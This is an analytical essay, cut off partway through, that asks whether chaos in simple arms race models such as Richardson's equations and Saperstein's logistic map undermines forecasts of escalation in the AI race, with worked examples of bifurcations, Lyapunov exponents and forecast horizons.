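# Does Chaos in Simple Arms Race Models Undermine Forecasts of AI Escalation?

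## What would a forecast of AI escalation have to predict, and what does a race model offer?

A race model is a small set of equations, or a game, that describes how rivals' efforts respond to one another. Those efforts may be weapons, military spending or, in recent work, the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Scholars have studied arms races with such models since the First World War, and in the 1980s a few physicists showed that even simple ones can be chaotic. A chaotic model has fixed rules and no element of chance. Its behaviour stays within bounds but never repeats, and two runs that start almost together separate exponentially until they are no more alike than runs that started far apart.

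That finding invites an argument about AI. Companies and governments are competing to build more capable systems, and a good deal hangs on whether the competition escalates or settles. The argument concludes that nobody can forecast which, and it has four steps:

1. Race models are nonlinear: a side's response is not in simple proportion to whatever provokes it.
2. Nonlinear race models can turn chaotic.
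3. The AI race resembles these models.
4. Chaos defeats forecasting.

The argument began with nuclear war. In a 1984 article in *Nature*, Alvin Saperstein, a theoretical physicist at Wayne State University, applied chaos theory to the transition from peace to war. He described war as a "breakdown in predictability", in which a faulty early warning radar or one person disobeying orders can lead to large and unforeseen changes. He was criticizing strategists who used mathematics to predict international events and assumed that things would stay predictable once a war began. But his conclusion was milder than the fourth step. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Can You Calculate the Unpredictable?* (1985), that a better version of his model might let foreign policy makers identify regions of potential chaos and avoid them, which would still be a form of forecasting.

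Grossmann and Mayer-Kress (1989) extended the idea in *Chaos in the international arms race*, which offered simple nonlinear models of arms build-ups between nations. Saperstein (1994), in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, asked whether predictions drawn from such models mean anything. Faber and Koppelaar (1995) point out in *Chaos Theory and Social Science* that both the 1984 and the 1989 paper close by leaving open how well their models correspond to real arms races. That question was therefore unsettled for missiles before anyone could claim that such models resemble an AI race.

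Nobody seems to have published the AI version of this argument in full, so the four steps above are a reconstruction, though an easy one for anybody who has read both literatures. Laird (2026), in *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management*, writes of AI and the "collapse of strategic predictability", but he uses "chaos" to mean ordinary disorder. The closest mathematical work is a preprint, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), which names the classic arms race models as an inspiration but doesn't test for chaos.

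### Four kinds of forecast

"Forecast" covers several different claims about the future, and chaos does not threaten them all equally.

A forecast of the path gives the level of each side's effort at each date, such as how much the leading American and Chinese developers will each spend on computing power next year and the year after.

A timing forecast predicts when something will cross a threshold. The usual example in AI is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with roughly human-level cognitive abilities. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examine whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the fast race itself. To act on either answer, a government would need some idea of when AGI might arrive.

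A forecast can also predict the regime, the type of behaviour a system shows in the long run: settling to a level, cycling, running away, or chaos. For AI, the current question about the regime is whether companies will race or show restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites both. Somebody who predicts whether firms will hold to a common pace is forecasting the regime, and can be right about it while being wrong about every firm's budget.

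Finally, a forecast can be a probability, such as a 5% chance that one state sabotages another's data centres before 2030. A single outcome can hardly refute it. We can judge such forecasts only over many cases, by checking whether events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty.

### Escalation, stability and the label "arms race"

Escalation means that rivals raise effort, risk or hostility in response to one another. AI developers escalate by spending and developing faster and by weakening safeguards, for example by testing for a shorter period before a release. States can also escalate through sabotage and armed conflict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a report on games in which players acted out AI races, describes races strictly between companies, races between companies with states behind them, and races directly between states. In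 most of the games, states raced through companies. Anyone who models a race between two rivals has to decide which kind of rivals they are, and the choice matters because companies can go bankrupt and states can use military force.

Stability has two easily confused meanings. In the older race models, it means that effort returns to its earlier level after a disturbance. In the study of war, it means that neither side gains by attacking. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) connects the two with a game in which two equal states choose in each period whether to build a unit of arms and whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has some fixed multiple of the defender's arms. When the states value conquest enough and are patient enough, both build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other adds none, then stop. If the attacker needs twice the defender's arms,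 they stop at two units each; if it needs one and a half times as many, they stop at three. The build-up leads to peace in this case, but when the losses from war are small enough or conquest is attractive enough, the states fight at the outset to avoid the cost of building. So forecasting that spending will level off is not enough to forecast the risk of war.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree the label "arms race" does not fit AI competition as a whole, chiefly because an arms race is about weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They often write "technology race" instead, though they accept that an arms race could happen in military applications of AI.

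The term "arms race" is disputed even for the nuclear competition of the Cold War. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, argue that scholars have no common definition of an arms race, and they cite the strategist Colin Gray, who gave up on defining the term usefully after 25 years of study. They also cite two classified American studies of the Cold War competition, completed in 1973 and 1981. Both found that the superpowers responded to each other slowly and selectively, and that domestic budgets, organisations and strategic habits also shaped those responses. China kept a small nuclear force for half a century alongside two enormous ones. Costlow, Peters and Balzer grant that rivals' arsenals have some influence. They have a stake in the conclusion, since they want the United States free to adjust its nuclear forces, but the studies they cite are evidence against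 the tight loop of action and reaction that a race model describes.

*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) accepts that AI competition may not be an arms race but keeps the feedback loop, describing the competition as a security dilemma, in which each side's search for safety makes the other feel less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the mere possibility of a very fast route to superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma and arms race. It cites a 2024 recommendation to the US government, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. According to *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, the arms race framing itself shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy in the United States and China. If so, calling the competition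 a race may strengthen the responses that drive it.

### Richardson's equations

The model behind most of this work comes from Lewis Fry Richardson. He worked on a long paper about the "mathematical psychology of war" while serving with an ambulance corps in the First World War, and, as Nautilus' *Cloudy with a Chance of War* recounts, he was looking in the same years for a way to forecast the weather by calculation. He thought that "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical" guide people into war, and he wrote the conflict between two countries as

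dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, explain the symbols as follows.

- x and y are the armament levels, or the armament spending, of the two countries, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which these change.
- k and l measure threat: how strongly each country builds in response to what the other has.
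- a and b measure the burden of a country's own arms, which holds it back.
- g and h measure hostility: a constant push that is there whatever the levels are. They can be negative, which amounts to goodwill.

The state variables x and y change as the model runs. The parameters k, l, a, b, g and h are fixed numbers that set how x and y change. The modeller chooses which quantities to treat as state variables and which to hold fixed. For example, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) first treats the capabilities of a cyber attacker and a defender as fixed, then in its final chapter makes them state variables that grow as each side invests.

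The equations can also describe AI spending. If x and y are the yearly AI spending of two developers, then k and l are their fear of falling behind, a and b the restraint imposed by cost, and g and h the customers they would pursue even without a rival. Whether to call this an arms race then depends on the relative sizes of these terms. Costlow and colleagues are in effect claiming that k and l are small and that g and h account for most of the growth in spending.

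The two sides are in balance when neither spending level is changing, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the pair gives the balance levels

X = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

Y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl)

To see whether spending returns to these levels after a disturbance, write u and v for the distances of x and y from X and Y. The constants g and h drop out, which leaves du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. Now look for a solution in which both distances grow or shrink at one common rate λ, so that du/dt = λu and dv/dt = λv. Then (λ + a)u = kv and (λ + b)v = lu. Multiplying these two equations and cancelling uv gives

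(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl

This is a quadratic in λ with the roots

λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]

Both roots are real because the quantity under the square root is positive. The lower root is always negative. The upper root is negative when the square root is smaller than a + b, which simplifies to ab > kl after squaring both sides. This is Richardson's stability condition, which Faria and Martynyuk interpret as self-restraint (ab) outweighing mutual fear (kl).

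If one side permanently spends a dollar more, its rival ends up spending k/a dollars more, and the first side responds with a further l/b dollars for each of those. One round of responses therefore adds kl/ab dollars to the first side's spending. If kl/ab is below one, the increases shrink toward zero over successive rounds.

Consider two cases with illustrative numbers, where spending is in billions of dollars a year and time is in years. In both, a = b = 0.5, g = h = 20, and the two sides start at 60 and 20. In the stable case, k = l = 0.3, so kl = 0.09, which is below ab = 0.25. In the runaway case, k = l = 0.6, so kl = 0.36, which is above ab.

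| Year | Stable case, first side | Stable case, second side | Runaway case, first side | Runaway case, second side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 77.6 | 195.8 | 195.6 |
| 10 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 452 | 452 |
| 20 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 1,573 | 1,573 |

In the stable case, spending approaches the balance of 100 each. In the runaway case, the formula for the balance gives −200, an impossible level of spending, and combined spending grows without limit. The regime changes where kl = ab, which for these numbers means k = l = 0.5. Such a parameter value is called a bifurcation.

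Delay can produce a bifurcation too. Faria and Martynyuk analysed a version in which each side reacts to what its own and its rival's levels were some time earlier. In the stable case above, their formula shows that the balance stays stable only if the delay is less than a limit of just under two years. Beyond that, each side keeps reacting to an outdated situation, and spending swings ever more widely around the balance, even though restraint still outweighs fear. An earlier analysis had set the limit three times too high. Faria and Martynyuk acknowledge that using a single delay is a simplification, but intelligence, budget debates and construction take time for data centres just as they do for missiles.

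### Why the linear model cannot be chaotic

Richardson's model is linear, meaning that every response is proportional to its cause. Its solutions are the balance level plus two terms, each of which grows or shrinks exponentially at one of the two rates λ. The gap between two runs with different starting points grows or shrinks at the same rates, wherever the runs are. If both rates are negative, the gap closes. If one is positive, the gap widens exponentially, but the runs also move away from the balance level without limit. Chaos requires the gap to widen while the runs stay within bounds, so a linear model like this one cannot be chaotic.

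The runaway case is fairly easy to forecast. Suppose someone measures combined starting spending as 81 when it is really 80, an error of 1.25%. After twenty years the error has grown to about 7, but actual combined spending has reached 3,147, so the forecast is off by less than 0.25%.

The starting point can still matter a great deal if we keep the runaway numbers but replace hostility with goodwill, so that g = h = −20. The balance point is then 200 each, and it is unstable. If combined spending starts at 401, it grows without limit, and if it starts at 399, it falls towards zero. A forecaster whose measurements are close to 400 can't tell which will happen. Far from 400, small measurement errors don't change the outcome, whereas in a chaotic model they ruin the forecast of the path almost everywhere.

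Fearon observes that states in the Richardson model react automatically and make no decisions about arms or attack. A forecast from the model can therefore include a treaty between governments, or a pact among AI companies to slow down, only if someone changes the parameters from outside.

So the founding race model doesn't support the four-step argument, because the argument's first step is false of that model. The chaotic models are later alterations of Richardson's. In *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997), Feichtinger, Behrens and Prskawetz found chaos after making the responses nonlinear and unequal. They also replaced Richardson's differential equations, in which spending changes continuously, with a map, a model that jumps from one time step to the next, as a government does when it sets its budget once a year. Physics World's *Chaos and the arms race* (1998) describes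 another variant, by Masaki Tomochi and Mitsuo Kono.

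## How does a simple race equation become chaotic, and how soon does the forecast fail?

Saperstein kept Richardson's idea of two rivals reacting to each other and changed the shape of the reaction. In his 1984 map, x and y are the shares of their resources that two rivals spend on arms, so both lie between 0 and 1. In each period, each side looks at the share its rival has just spent and sets its own share for the next period:

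x(t+1) = 4a·y(t)·(1 − y(t))

y(t+1) = 4b·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

The parameters a and b also lie between 0 and 1. Here they measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, so they are closer to Richardson's k and l. He used a and b for the restraint that comes from cost.

If a = 0.8 and the rival spends 10% of its resources on arms, the first side spends 4 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 29%. The response rises to 67% when the rival spends 30%, and to 80% when the rival spends half. It then falls, returning to 67% when the rival spends 70% and to 29% when the rival spends 90%. The curve is a parabola that peaks when the rival spends half. The factor of 4 makes the height of the peak equal to a, so a is the largest share the first side will ever spend.

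The curve rises at first because (1 − y) is close to one when y is small, so the first side responds nearly in proportion to the threat, much as in Richardson's equations. The later fall is odder, since it means that a rival putting nine tenths of its resources into weapons provokes no more reaction than one putting in a tenth. A government might still behave this way, either because it expects such a rival to ruin its own economy or because it concludes that it can't keep up and decides to save its money. An AI company could reason in either way about a competitor that was sinking nearly all its capital into computing power. But the fall begins only when the rival spends more than half its resources, which countries have rarely done outside total war. The chaos depends on this fall, because spending would settle if both sides always stayed on the rising half of the curve.

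Each side's next budget depends on its rival's last budget, not on its own. Faber and Koppelaar explain that an equation linking a country's spending only to its own past can describe how the spending develops but not what causes it. Including the rival's spending turns the equation into a claim about why a country arms.

### From a settled level to chaos

Suppose the rivals are equal, meaning that a = b and both start at the same share. Then x and y stay equal for ever and the two equations reduce to one:

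x(t+1) = 4a·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

This is the logistic map, best known as a model of animal populations that breed quickly until they run short of food. In a 1991 working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, Campbell and Mayer-Kress began with Malthus's model of population growth, added nonlinear effects, and went on to what they called "caricatures" of weather prediction and the international arms race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) also uses the logistic map as its model chaotic system, with a single parameter running from one to four in place of 4a.

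The race is in balance when the next share equals the present one. Setting x = 4a·x·(1 − x) and dividing by x gives the balance level 1 − 1/(4a). Zero is also a balance, but when a is above 0.25 even a little spending grows away from it. After a small disturbance, each step multiplies the distance from the balance by the slope of the curve there, so the slope determines whether the race returns. The slope is 4a(1 − 2x) in general and 2 − 4a at the balance.

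With a = 0.6, the slope is −0.4. If spending is one point above the balance this year, it will be 0.4 points below it next year and 0.16 points above it the year after, so it settles. With a = 0.8, the slope is −1.2. One point above the balance becomes 1.2 points below it, then 1.44 points above it, and spending moves away from the balance even though the balance still exists. The change comes at a = 0.75, where the slope, 2 − 4a, equals −1. Above that value, small deviations grow because each side overreacts to the other's overreaction.

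What happens next depends on how far above 0.75 the parameter lies. Faber and Koppelaar take the remaining thresholds from Saperstein's paper.

| Value of a | Long-run behaviour of equal rivals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Spending dies out | a = 0.2: falls to 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | Settles at one level | a = 0.6: settles at 0.583 |
| 0.75 to 0.862 | Alternates between two levels | a = 0.8: 0.513, 0.799, repeating |
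| 0.862 to 0.892 | Cycles of 4, then 8, then 16 steps and so on | a = 0.875: 0.383, 0.827, 0.501, 0.875, repeating |
| Above 0.892 | Chaos, broken by windows of regular cycles | a = 0.95: never repeats; a = 0.958: 0.50, 0.96, 0.15, repeating |

The doublings come closer and closer together. The two-step cycle lasts over a range of 0.11 in a, while all the longer doublings together fit into a range of 0.03. Beyond that the race is chaotic, except in windows of a where it settles into a regular cycle. The widest window, where the race falls into a three-step cycle, begins at about a = 0.957 and is less than 0.01 wide. A modeller who knew only that a was between 0.95 and 0.96 could not tell whether the race was chaotic.

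In a passage that Faber and Koppelaar quote, Saperstein wrote that in the chaotic regime any path soon fills the whole interval from 0 to 1 and "prediction is impossible". Both claims are too strong for most of the regime. The paths fill the interval only when a = 1. When a = 0.9, spending alternates each year between two separate bands, one from 0.324 to 0.600 and the other from 0.788 to 0.900. Nobody could forecast the exact share far ahead, but anybody who had seen one high year could forecast which later years would be high or low for as long as a stayed the same.

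As in Richardson's model, the parameters change only when something outside the model changes them, so spending never passes from one regime to another by itself. Faber and Koppelaar object that nobody has a theory of what would cause the shift. This matters for Saperstein's analogy with the outbreak of war. He used European military spending in the 1930s to try to estimate which regime real races were in, but his equations don't describe how a race moves between regimes.

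### When the rivals are not identical

Equal rivals that start at the same share are a special case. If the two countries have the same a but different starting shares, the race is two separate logistic maps, each of which switches from one country to the other every year. This year's x determines next year's y, which determines the x of the year after. This year's y determines next year's x, which starts the other chain, and neither chain affects the other.

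In the chaotic regime this makes little difference, because each chain is chaotic on its own, but in the two-step regime it matters. With a = b = 0.8, if one side spends 0.799 and the other 0.513, the first will keep responding to 0.513 with 0.799, and the second to 0.799 with 0.513. Neither side's spending cycles, and the first permanently outspends the second even though their parameters are identical. Only their starting levels determine whether they end up in this pattern or in a shared cycle of ups and downs.

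When a and b differ, one strongly reactive side can make the whole race chaotic. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the race is chaotic even though the second side is moderate. That side never spends more than half its resources, and a race between two sides like it would settle down. The chaos arises because the first side reacts to small changes in the second side's budget with large changes in its own, which then feed back to the second side. The error grows more slowly than when both sides have a = 1, doubling on average no faster than once every two steps. If b falls to 0.25, the race settles, with the first side at about 0.68 and the second at about 0.22. In this model, then, one side's restraint can calm the race, but only if that side restrains itself a great deal.

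### Two races that start almost together

Suppose two equal rivals have a = b = 1, the most reactive case the map allows. Both sides start by spending 20.0% of their resources on arms in one race and 20.1% in another.

| Step | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
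| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 | 0.513 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 | 0.842 |

For about six steps the two races look almost the same, and either one would be a good forecast of the other. At step nine they differ by half the possible range. At step ten the first pair of rivals has almost disarmed, while the second pair is spending 99% of its resources on weapons.

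Running the equation again from exactly 0.200 gives exactly the left-hand column. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some popular accounts take chaos to refute determinism, largely because they confuse determinism with predictability. The starting point fixes the whole path, but a forecaster never knows that point exactly. Even a computer that carries sixteen decimal digits loses this path after about fifty steps, because its rounding errors grow just as the 0.001 difference did.

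An error in the parameter has the same effect as an error in the starting point. Two races that both start at exactly 0.200, one with a = 1 and the other with a = 0.999, stay within 0.06 of each other for thirteen steps. At step fifteen, the rivals in the first race spend 0.4% of their resources on arms, while those in the second spend 64%.

Mathematicians call this exponential separation sensitive dependence. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, demonstrated it in a weather model in 1963, and the word "chaos" became common after a 1975 mathematics paper. Sensitive dependence holds for almost all starting points. When a = 1, a race that starts at exactly the balance level of 0.75 stays there. A race that starts at 0.751 goes to 0.748, then 0.754, then 0.742, swinging wider each time, and reaches 0.949 by step eight.

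The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Robert Batterman, traces chaos to stretching and folding. Stretching pulls neighbouring paths apart, and folding brings them back into a limited space so that the stretching can continue. In Saperstein's map, the steep sides of the parabola do the stretching. The folding happens at the peak and depends on the odd falling half of the curve, which gives a rival's 70% the same response as a rival's 30%.

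### The Lyapunov exponent

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which nearby paths separate. If two paths start a small distance d apart, then after t steps the gap is roughly

d × e^(λt)

as long as it remains small. A negative λ means that the paths converge, as they do in the settled regime, where at a = 0.6 the exponent is the logarithm of 0.4, or about −0.92. A positive λ means that they separate. To compute the exponent for a map, follow one path, take the slope of the curve at every point it visits, ignore minus signs, and average the logarithms of those slopes.

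For a = 1 there is a shortcut that gives the answer exactly. Any share x between 0 and 1 is the square of the sine of some angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees. Put x = sin²φ into the map and it becomes

4·sin²φ·(1 − sin²φ) = 4·sin²φ·cos²φ = sin²(2φ)

So each step of the race doubles the angle, and an angle that passes 90 degrees folds back. A small difference in angle between two paths also doubles at each step, so the exponent is ln 2, about 0.69. The two races above start at angles of 26.57 and 26.64 degrees, and after nine doublings that 0.07-degree gap grows to about 37 degrees, a large part of the 90-degree range.

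Measured in the shares themselves, the gap between the two races doubles only on average. In the table it more than triples between steps two and three, then shrinks by half between steps five and six. It shrinks because both races are near 0.5 at step five, where the parabola is almost level and different inputs give nearly the same output. Near 0 and 1 the curve's steepness is close to 4, so the gap can nearly quadruple in a single step. How long a forecast stays accurate therefore depends partly on where the race is when the forecast is made.

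The error grows more slowly at lower values of a. At a = 0.95 the exponent is about 0.43, so the error doubles roughly every 1.6 steps. At a = 0.9 it is about 0.18, and doubling takes nearly four steps. Feichtinger and colleagues calculated this exponent to support their claim of chaos in a Richardson-type model. The exponent is easy to calculate from an equation but much harder to estimate from a short, noisy record of budgets. *Chaos Theory in the Social Sciences*, a 1996 collection edited by Kiel and Elliott, has a chapter on measuring it and another in which Saperstein returns to the stability of hostile nations.

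### The forecast horizon

The forecast horizon is the time until the initial error has grown too large for the forecast to be useful. Turning the growth formula round gives

steps = (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

How much forecast error to tolerate is a judgment call, but 0.3, or 30 percentage points of total resources, is a reasonable limit for the race with a = 1. The shares at randomly chosen moments in two unrelated races of this kind would differ by about 0.4 on average, so a forecast that is wrong by 0.3 is not much better than a guess.

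With λ = ln 2, the formula gives the number of doublings needed for the initial error to reach the limit. An error of 1 point reaches 30 points after log₂30, or 4.9, doublings, and an error of 0.1 points does so after 8.2. The simulated races match these figures. When they start from 0.20 and 0.21, the gap grows from 0.12 at step four to 0.38 at step five. In the table, where the starting gap was 0.001, it grows from 0.27 at step eight to 0.51 at step nine.

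To turn steps into dates, we need to know how long a step lasts, which the equation doesn't specify. If governments set military budgets once a year, a step is a year. AI companies revise their plans much more often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one Capabilities Index, and a model has typically led that index for roughly seven weeks before another overtook it. If we assume, purely for illustration, that every change of leader prompts each company to reconsider its effort, a step is seven weeks.

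| Initial error, in percentage points | Steps until the error is 30 points | With yearly budgets | With seven-week steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 years | 11 weeks |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 years | 34 weeks |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 8.2 years | 58 weeks |
| 0.01 | 11.6 | 11.6 years | 81 weeks |

The last column is the weakest because no one has shown that AI companies respond once per change of leader, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do. A company can rush out a release in seven weeks but can't build a data centre in that time, and many models that take the lead were in training long before the model they displaced came out. If the relevant response is building computing capacity, a step is closer to a year or more, and the yearly column is the better guide. It is also unclear whether a value of a near 1 describes these companies.

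In any chaotic race, better data extends the forecast only a little. Measuring the starting point ten times more accurately adds 3.3 steps, whether the error falls from 10 points to 1 or from 0.1 to 0.01. With yearly budgets that is a little over three years, which a defence ministry might well pay for, but with seven-week steps it is less than six months. The largest starting errors in the table are more worrying for outside forecasters. If an analyst knows the share of resources a private company is putting into its next model only to within ten points, the forecast fails before the second response.

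The horizon also depends on a. At a = 0.95, an error of one point takes about eight steps to reach 30, compared with five at a = 1. At a = 0.9, the error never reaches 30 if the two paths start in the same band, because each band is less than 30 points wide, so the forecaster would have to pick a stricter limit. Saperstein's "prediction is impossible" should therefore apply only to the path beyond a certain horizon, which we can calculate if we trust the equation.

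Campbell and Mayer-Kress hold that results from chaos theory can improve short-term predictions even for systems that appear completely random. A series of budgets that looks random to a statistician may follow a simple curve relating each year's budget to the next, and someone who finds the curve can forecast next year's budget quite well. In the race with a = 1, an error of 0.1 points grows to only 4 points after five steps.

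### Why runaway growth is different

Richardson's runaway case has already shown that an error can grow exponentially without chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a plainer example, which also shows where a loose definition goes wrong. Take the map x(t+1) = c·x(t) with c = 1.1 and start at 0.5. Each step adds 10%, the values climb for ever, and they never come back near the start. One well-known definition, by the philosopher Stephen Kellert, describes chaos as unstable behaviour that never repeats in a deterministic nonlinear system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this growing map would count as chaotic under that definition when it plainly isn't. (The map is also linear, which ought to have excluded it anyway.)

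If a forecaster starts this race at 0.505 when the true figure is 0.500, after fifty steps the forecast is 59.3 and the true figure is 58.7. The absolute error has grown more than a hundredfold, but it is still 1% of the total. The Lyapunov exponent is positive (ln 1.1, or about 0.095), so a positive exponent doesn't show that a race is chaotic unless the race also stays within bounds.

The percentage error behaves differently in the two chaotic races above. It starts at half a percent, but at step nine the forecast of 0.449 is less than half the true figure of 0.962, and at step ten the forecast is nearly seven times too high.

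| | Runaway growth | Chaos |
|---|---|---|
| Level of spending | Grows without limit | Stays within a fixed range |
| Absolute error from a wrong starting point | Grows exponentially without limit | Grows exponentially, then stops at the width of the range |
| Percentage error from a wrong starting point | Constant | Grows until the forecast is useless |

People who write about AI easily confuse exponential growth with sensitive dependence, since spending on AI and the measured capability of AI systems have both grown roughly exponentially in recent years, and a small early lead can become an enormous absolute lead. Neither the growth nor the widening lead is sensitive dependence. If a company's spending doubles every year and an analyst's first figure is 1% too high, every later forecast is also 1% too high, an error too small to matter to anyone planning for the size of the industry.

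Forecasts of runaway growth also go wrong, because errors in the growth rate compound. If the true rate is 10% per step and the forecaster uses 12%, the forecast is 43% too high after twenty steps. But that error grows steadily and visibly, so the forecaster can correct the rate as data come in. In a chaotic race, the error isn't visible early on, and the two columns of the earlier table looked fine at step six.

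The escalation that most worries people, in which each side's effort drives the other's upward without end, belongs to the runaway regime, where the direction is easy to forecast. In a chaotic race, escalation always reverses. With a = 0.95, spending never rises above 95% and, once the race has settled into its range, never falls below 18%. Campbell and Mayer-Kress present this as an attractive feature of chaos, a picture of development with "bounded growth and limited resources" that does not end in stagnation. It is less attractive when a country's military effort swings that widely. Still, if the question is only whether spending will exceed some very high level, chaos is a smaller threat to the forecast than a wrong growth rate.

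### Other routes to chaos

Several models after Saperstein's parabola also produced chaos, so the argument doesn't rest on a single odd curve, although most of these models are related to that first one.

Grossmann and Mayer-Kress stayed closest to Saperstein's model. According to Faber and Koppelaar, they refined the definitions of his variables and ran simulations. Spending went from settled to chaotic much more sharply than in the single logistic equation, and at lower values of the parameter. The 0.892 threshold in the table above therefore applies to only one equation. A modest change in the definitions lowers the threshold, so a real race with a moderate reaction strength might be chaotic under one version and calm under the other.

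The year before, Saperstein and Mayer-Kress (1988) had modelled the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Its supporters and critics disagreed on whether it would calm the arms race or speed it up. In *A Nonlinear Dynamical Model of the Impact of SDI*, they found that a strongly accelerated build-up of either offensive or defensive weapons made the model's solutions unstable, and they interpreted this as a transition to chaos. Instability alone is not enough to show chaos, however. Saperstein's own map loses its stability at a = 0.75 and goes into a two-step cycle, while the solutions of Richardson's equations grow without limit when they become unstable. Showing chaos would require both a positive Lyapunov exponent and bounded paths.

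Hill (1992), in *Deterministic Quasi-Periodic Behavior of An Arms Race Model*, answers the standard objections to linear models of two-nation arms races with three models of increasing complexity, and describes the nations' behaviour in the last as chaotic. He concludes that when the parameters are large, decision makers may find it difficult to diagnose, manage and control the race. He adds that if unpredictability sometimes accompanies the outbreak of war, then war can come without exponential growth in armaments, so a government that watches only for a runaway build-up could miss it.

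Hill's terms are confusing because, in standard usage, quasi-periodic behaviour is an alternative to chaos. A quasi-periodic system combines regular rhythms that never quite line up, so it never repeats exactly, but neighbouring paths don't separate exponentially. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes the tides as quasi-periodic, and tide tables work years ahead. If Hill's last model is quasi-periodic in that sense, its wandering path would be fairly easy to forecast. It has a short forecast horizon only if it is chaotic in the strict sense, and an irregular graph isn't enough to tell which it is.

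Tomochi and Kono's 1998 model, as Physics World describes it, adds three influences to Richardson's equations. Enmity promotes armament, as in Germany after the First World War. Deterrence suppresses the growth of the race. A large difference in the size of two arsenals can push some states into irrational actions. Tomochi and Kono also found that slow responses to a crisis make the race more chaotic and more dangerous. This agrees with Richardson's linear equations, in which a late response makes spending swing ever more widely. If something also keeps those swings within bounds, chaos becomes possible.

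Slow responses can push a race from the settled regime into chaos, which limits how far ahead it can be forecast. But they also lengthen each step, and the forecast horizon in years is the number of predictable steps multiplied by their length. A race between governments that take a decade to respond to each other may be chaotic and still be predictable for longer than any official stays in office. A race between companies that respond to each other in weeks would need a much shorter reaction time to be settled, and if it did become chaotic, forecasts of its path would fail within about a year.

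## Is the chaos a fact about races or a product of how the models are built?

Saperstein's map and several related models are chaotic. But the chaos could come from choices the modellers made for convenience about how to treat time, how many quantities to follow, and how one side responds to another. If so, we can learn little from it about missiles or AI. Also, nobody has found chaos in the record of a real arms race.

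### Time in jumps

Here is about the simplest equation for an effort that grows fast at first and then meets a limit:

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x)

The variable x is a side's effort as a share of the most it can sustain, and g is the rate at which effort grows while it is still small. (Richardson used g and h for hostility. In this section g is a growth rate and h is the length of a time step.) Effort rises whenever x is below 1 and falls whenever x is above 1, so it always ends at 1. Zhou and Shen (2024) derive the exact solution, which can be written as

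x(t) = x₀ / (x₀ + (1 − x₀)·e^(−gt))

where x₀ is the starting effort. The exponential term dies away whatever the value of g, and x goes to 1.

Now suppose that whoever sets the effort looks at the situation only once every h years, works out the rate of change, and holds to it until the next look:

x(t + h) = x(t) + g·h·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

When effort is close to its limit, each step multiplies its distance from the limit by about 1 − gh. If gh is below 1, the distance shrinks smoothly. If gh is between 1 and 2, effort overshoots the limit at each step, but by less each time. If gh is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, and effort no longer settles.

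To find where chaos starts, rescale the effort by writing X = x·gh/(1 + gh). The stepwise equation becomes

X(t + h) = (1 + gh)·X(t)·(1 − X(t))

which is the logistic map with 1 + gh in place of Saperstein's 4a. His race stopped settling at 4a = 3 and became chaotic near 4a = 3.57. The stepwise race therefore stops settling at gh = 2 and becomes chaotic near gh = 2.57.

If g is 1 a year, the starting effort is 0.1 and h is 0.25, so that someone revises the effort every three months, then gh is 0.25 and the steps follow the exact solution closely. After one, two, three and five years the stepwise effort is 0.22, 0.42, 0.67 and 0.95, against exact values of 0.23, 0.45, 0.69 and 0.94. If h is 2.7 years, gh is 2.7 and the steps no longer follow the exact solution.

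| Year | Exact solution | Revised every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2.7 | 0.623 | 0.343 |
| 5.4 | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| 8.1 | 0.997 | 1.076 |
| 10.8 | 1.000 | 0.855 |
| 13.5 | 1.000 | 1.190 |
| 16.2 | 1.000 | 0.580 |
| 18.9 | 1.000 | 1.238 |
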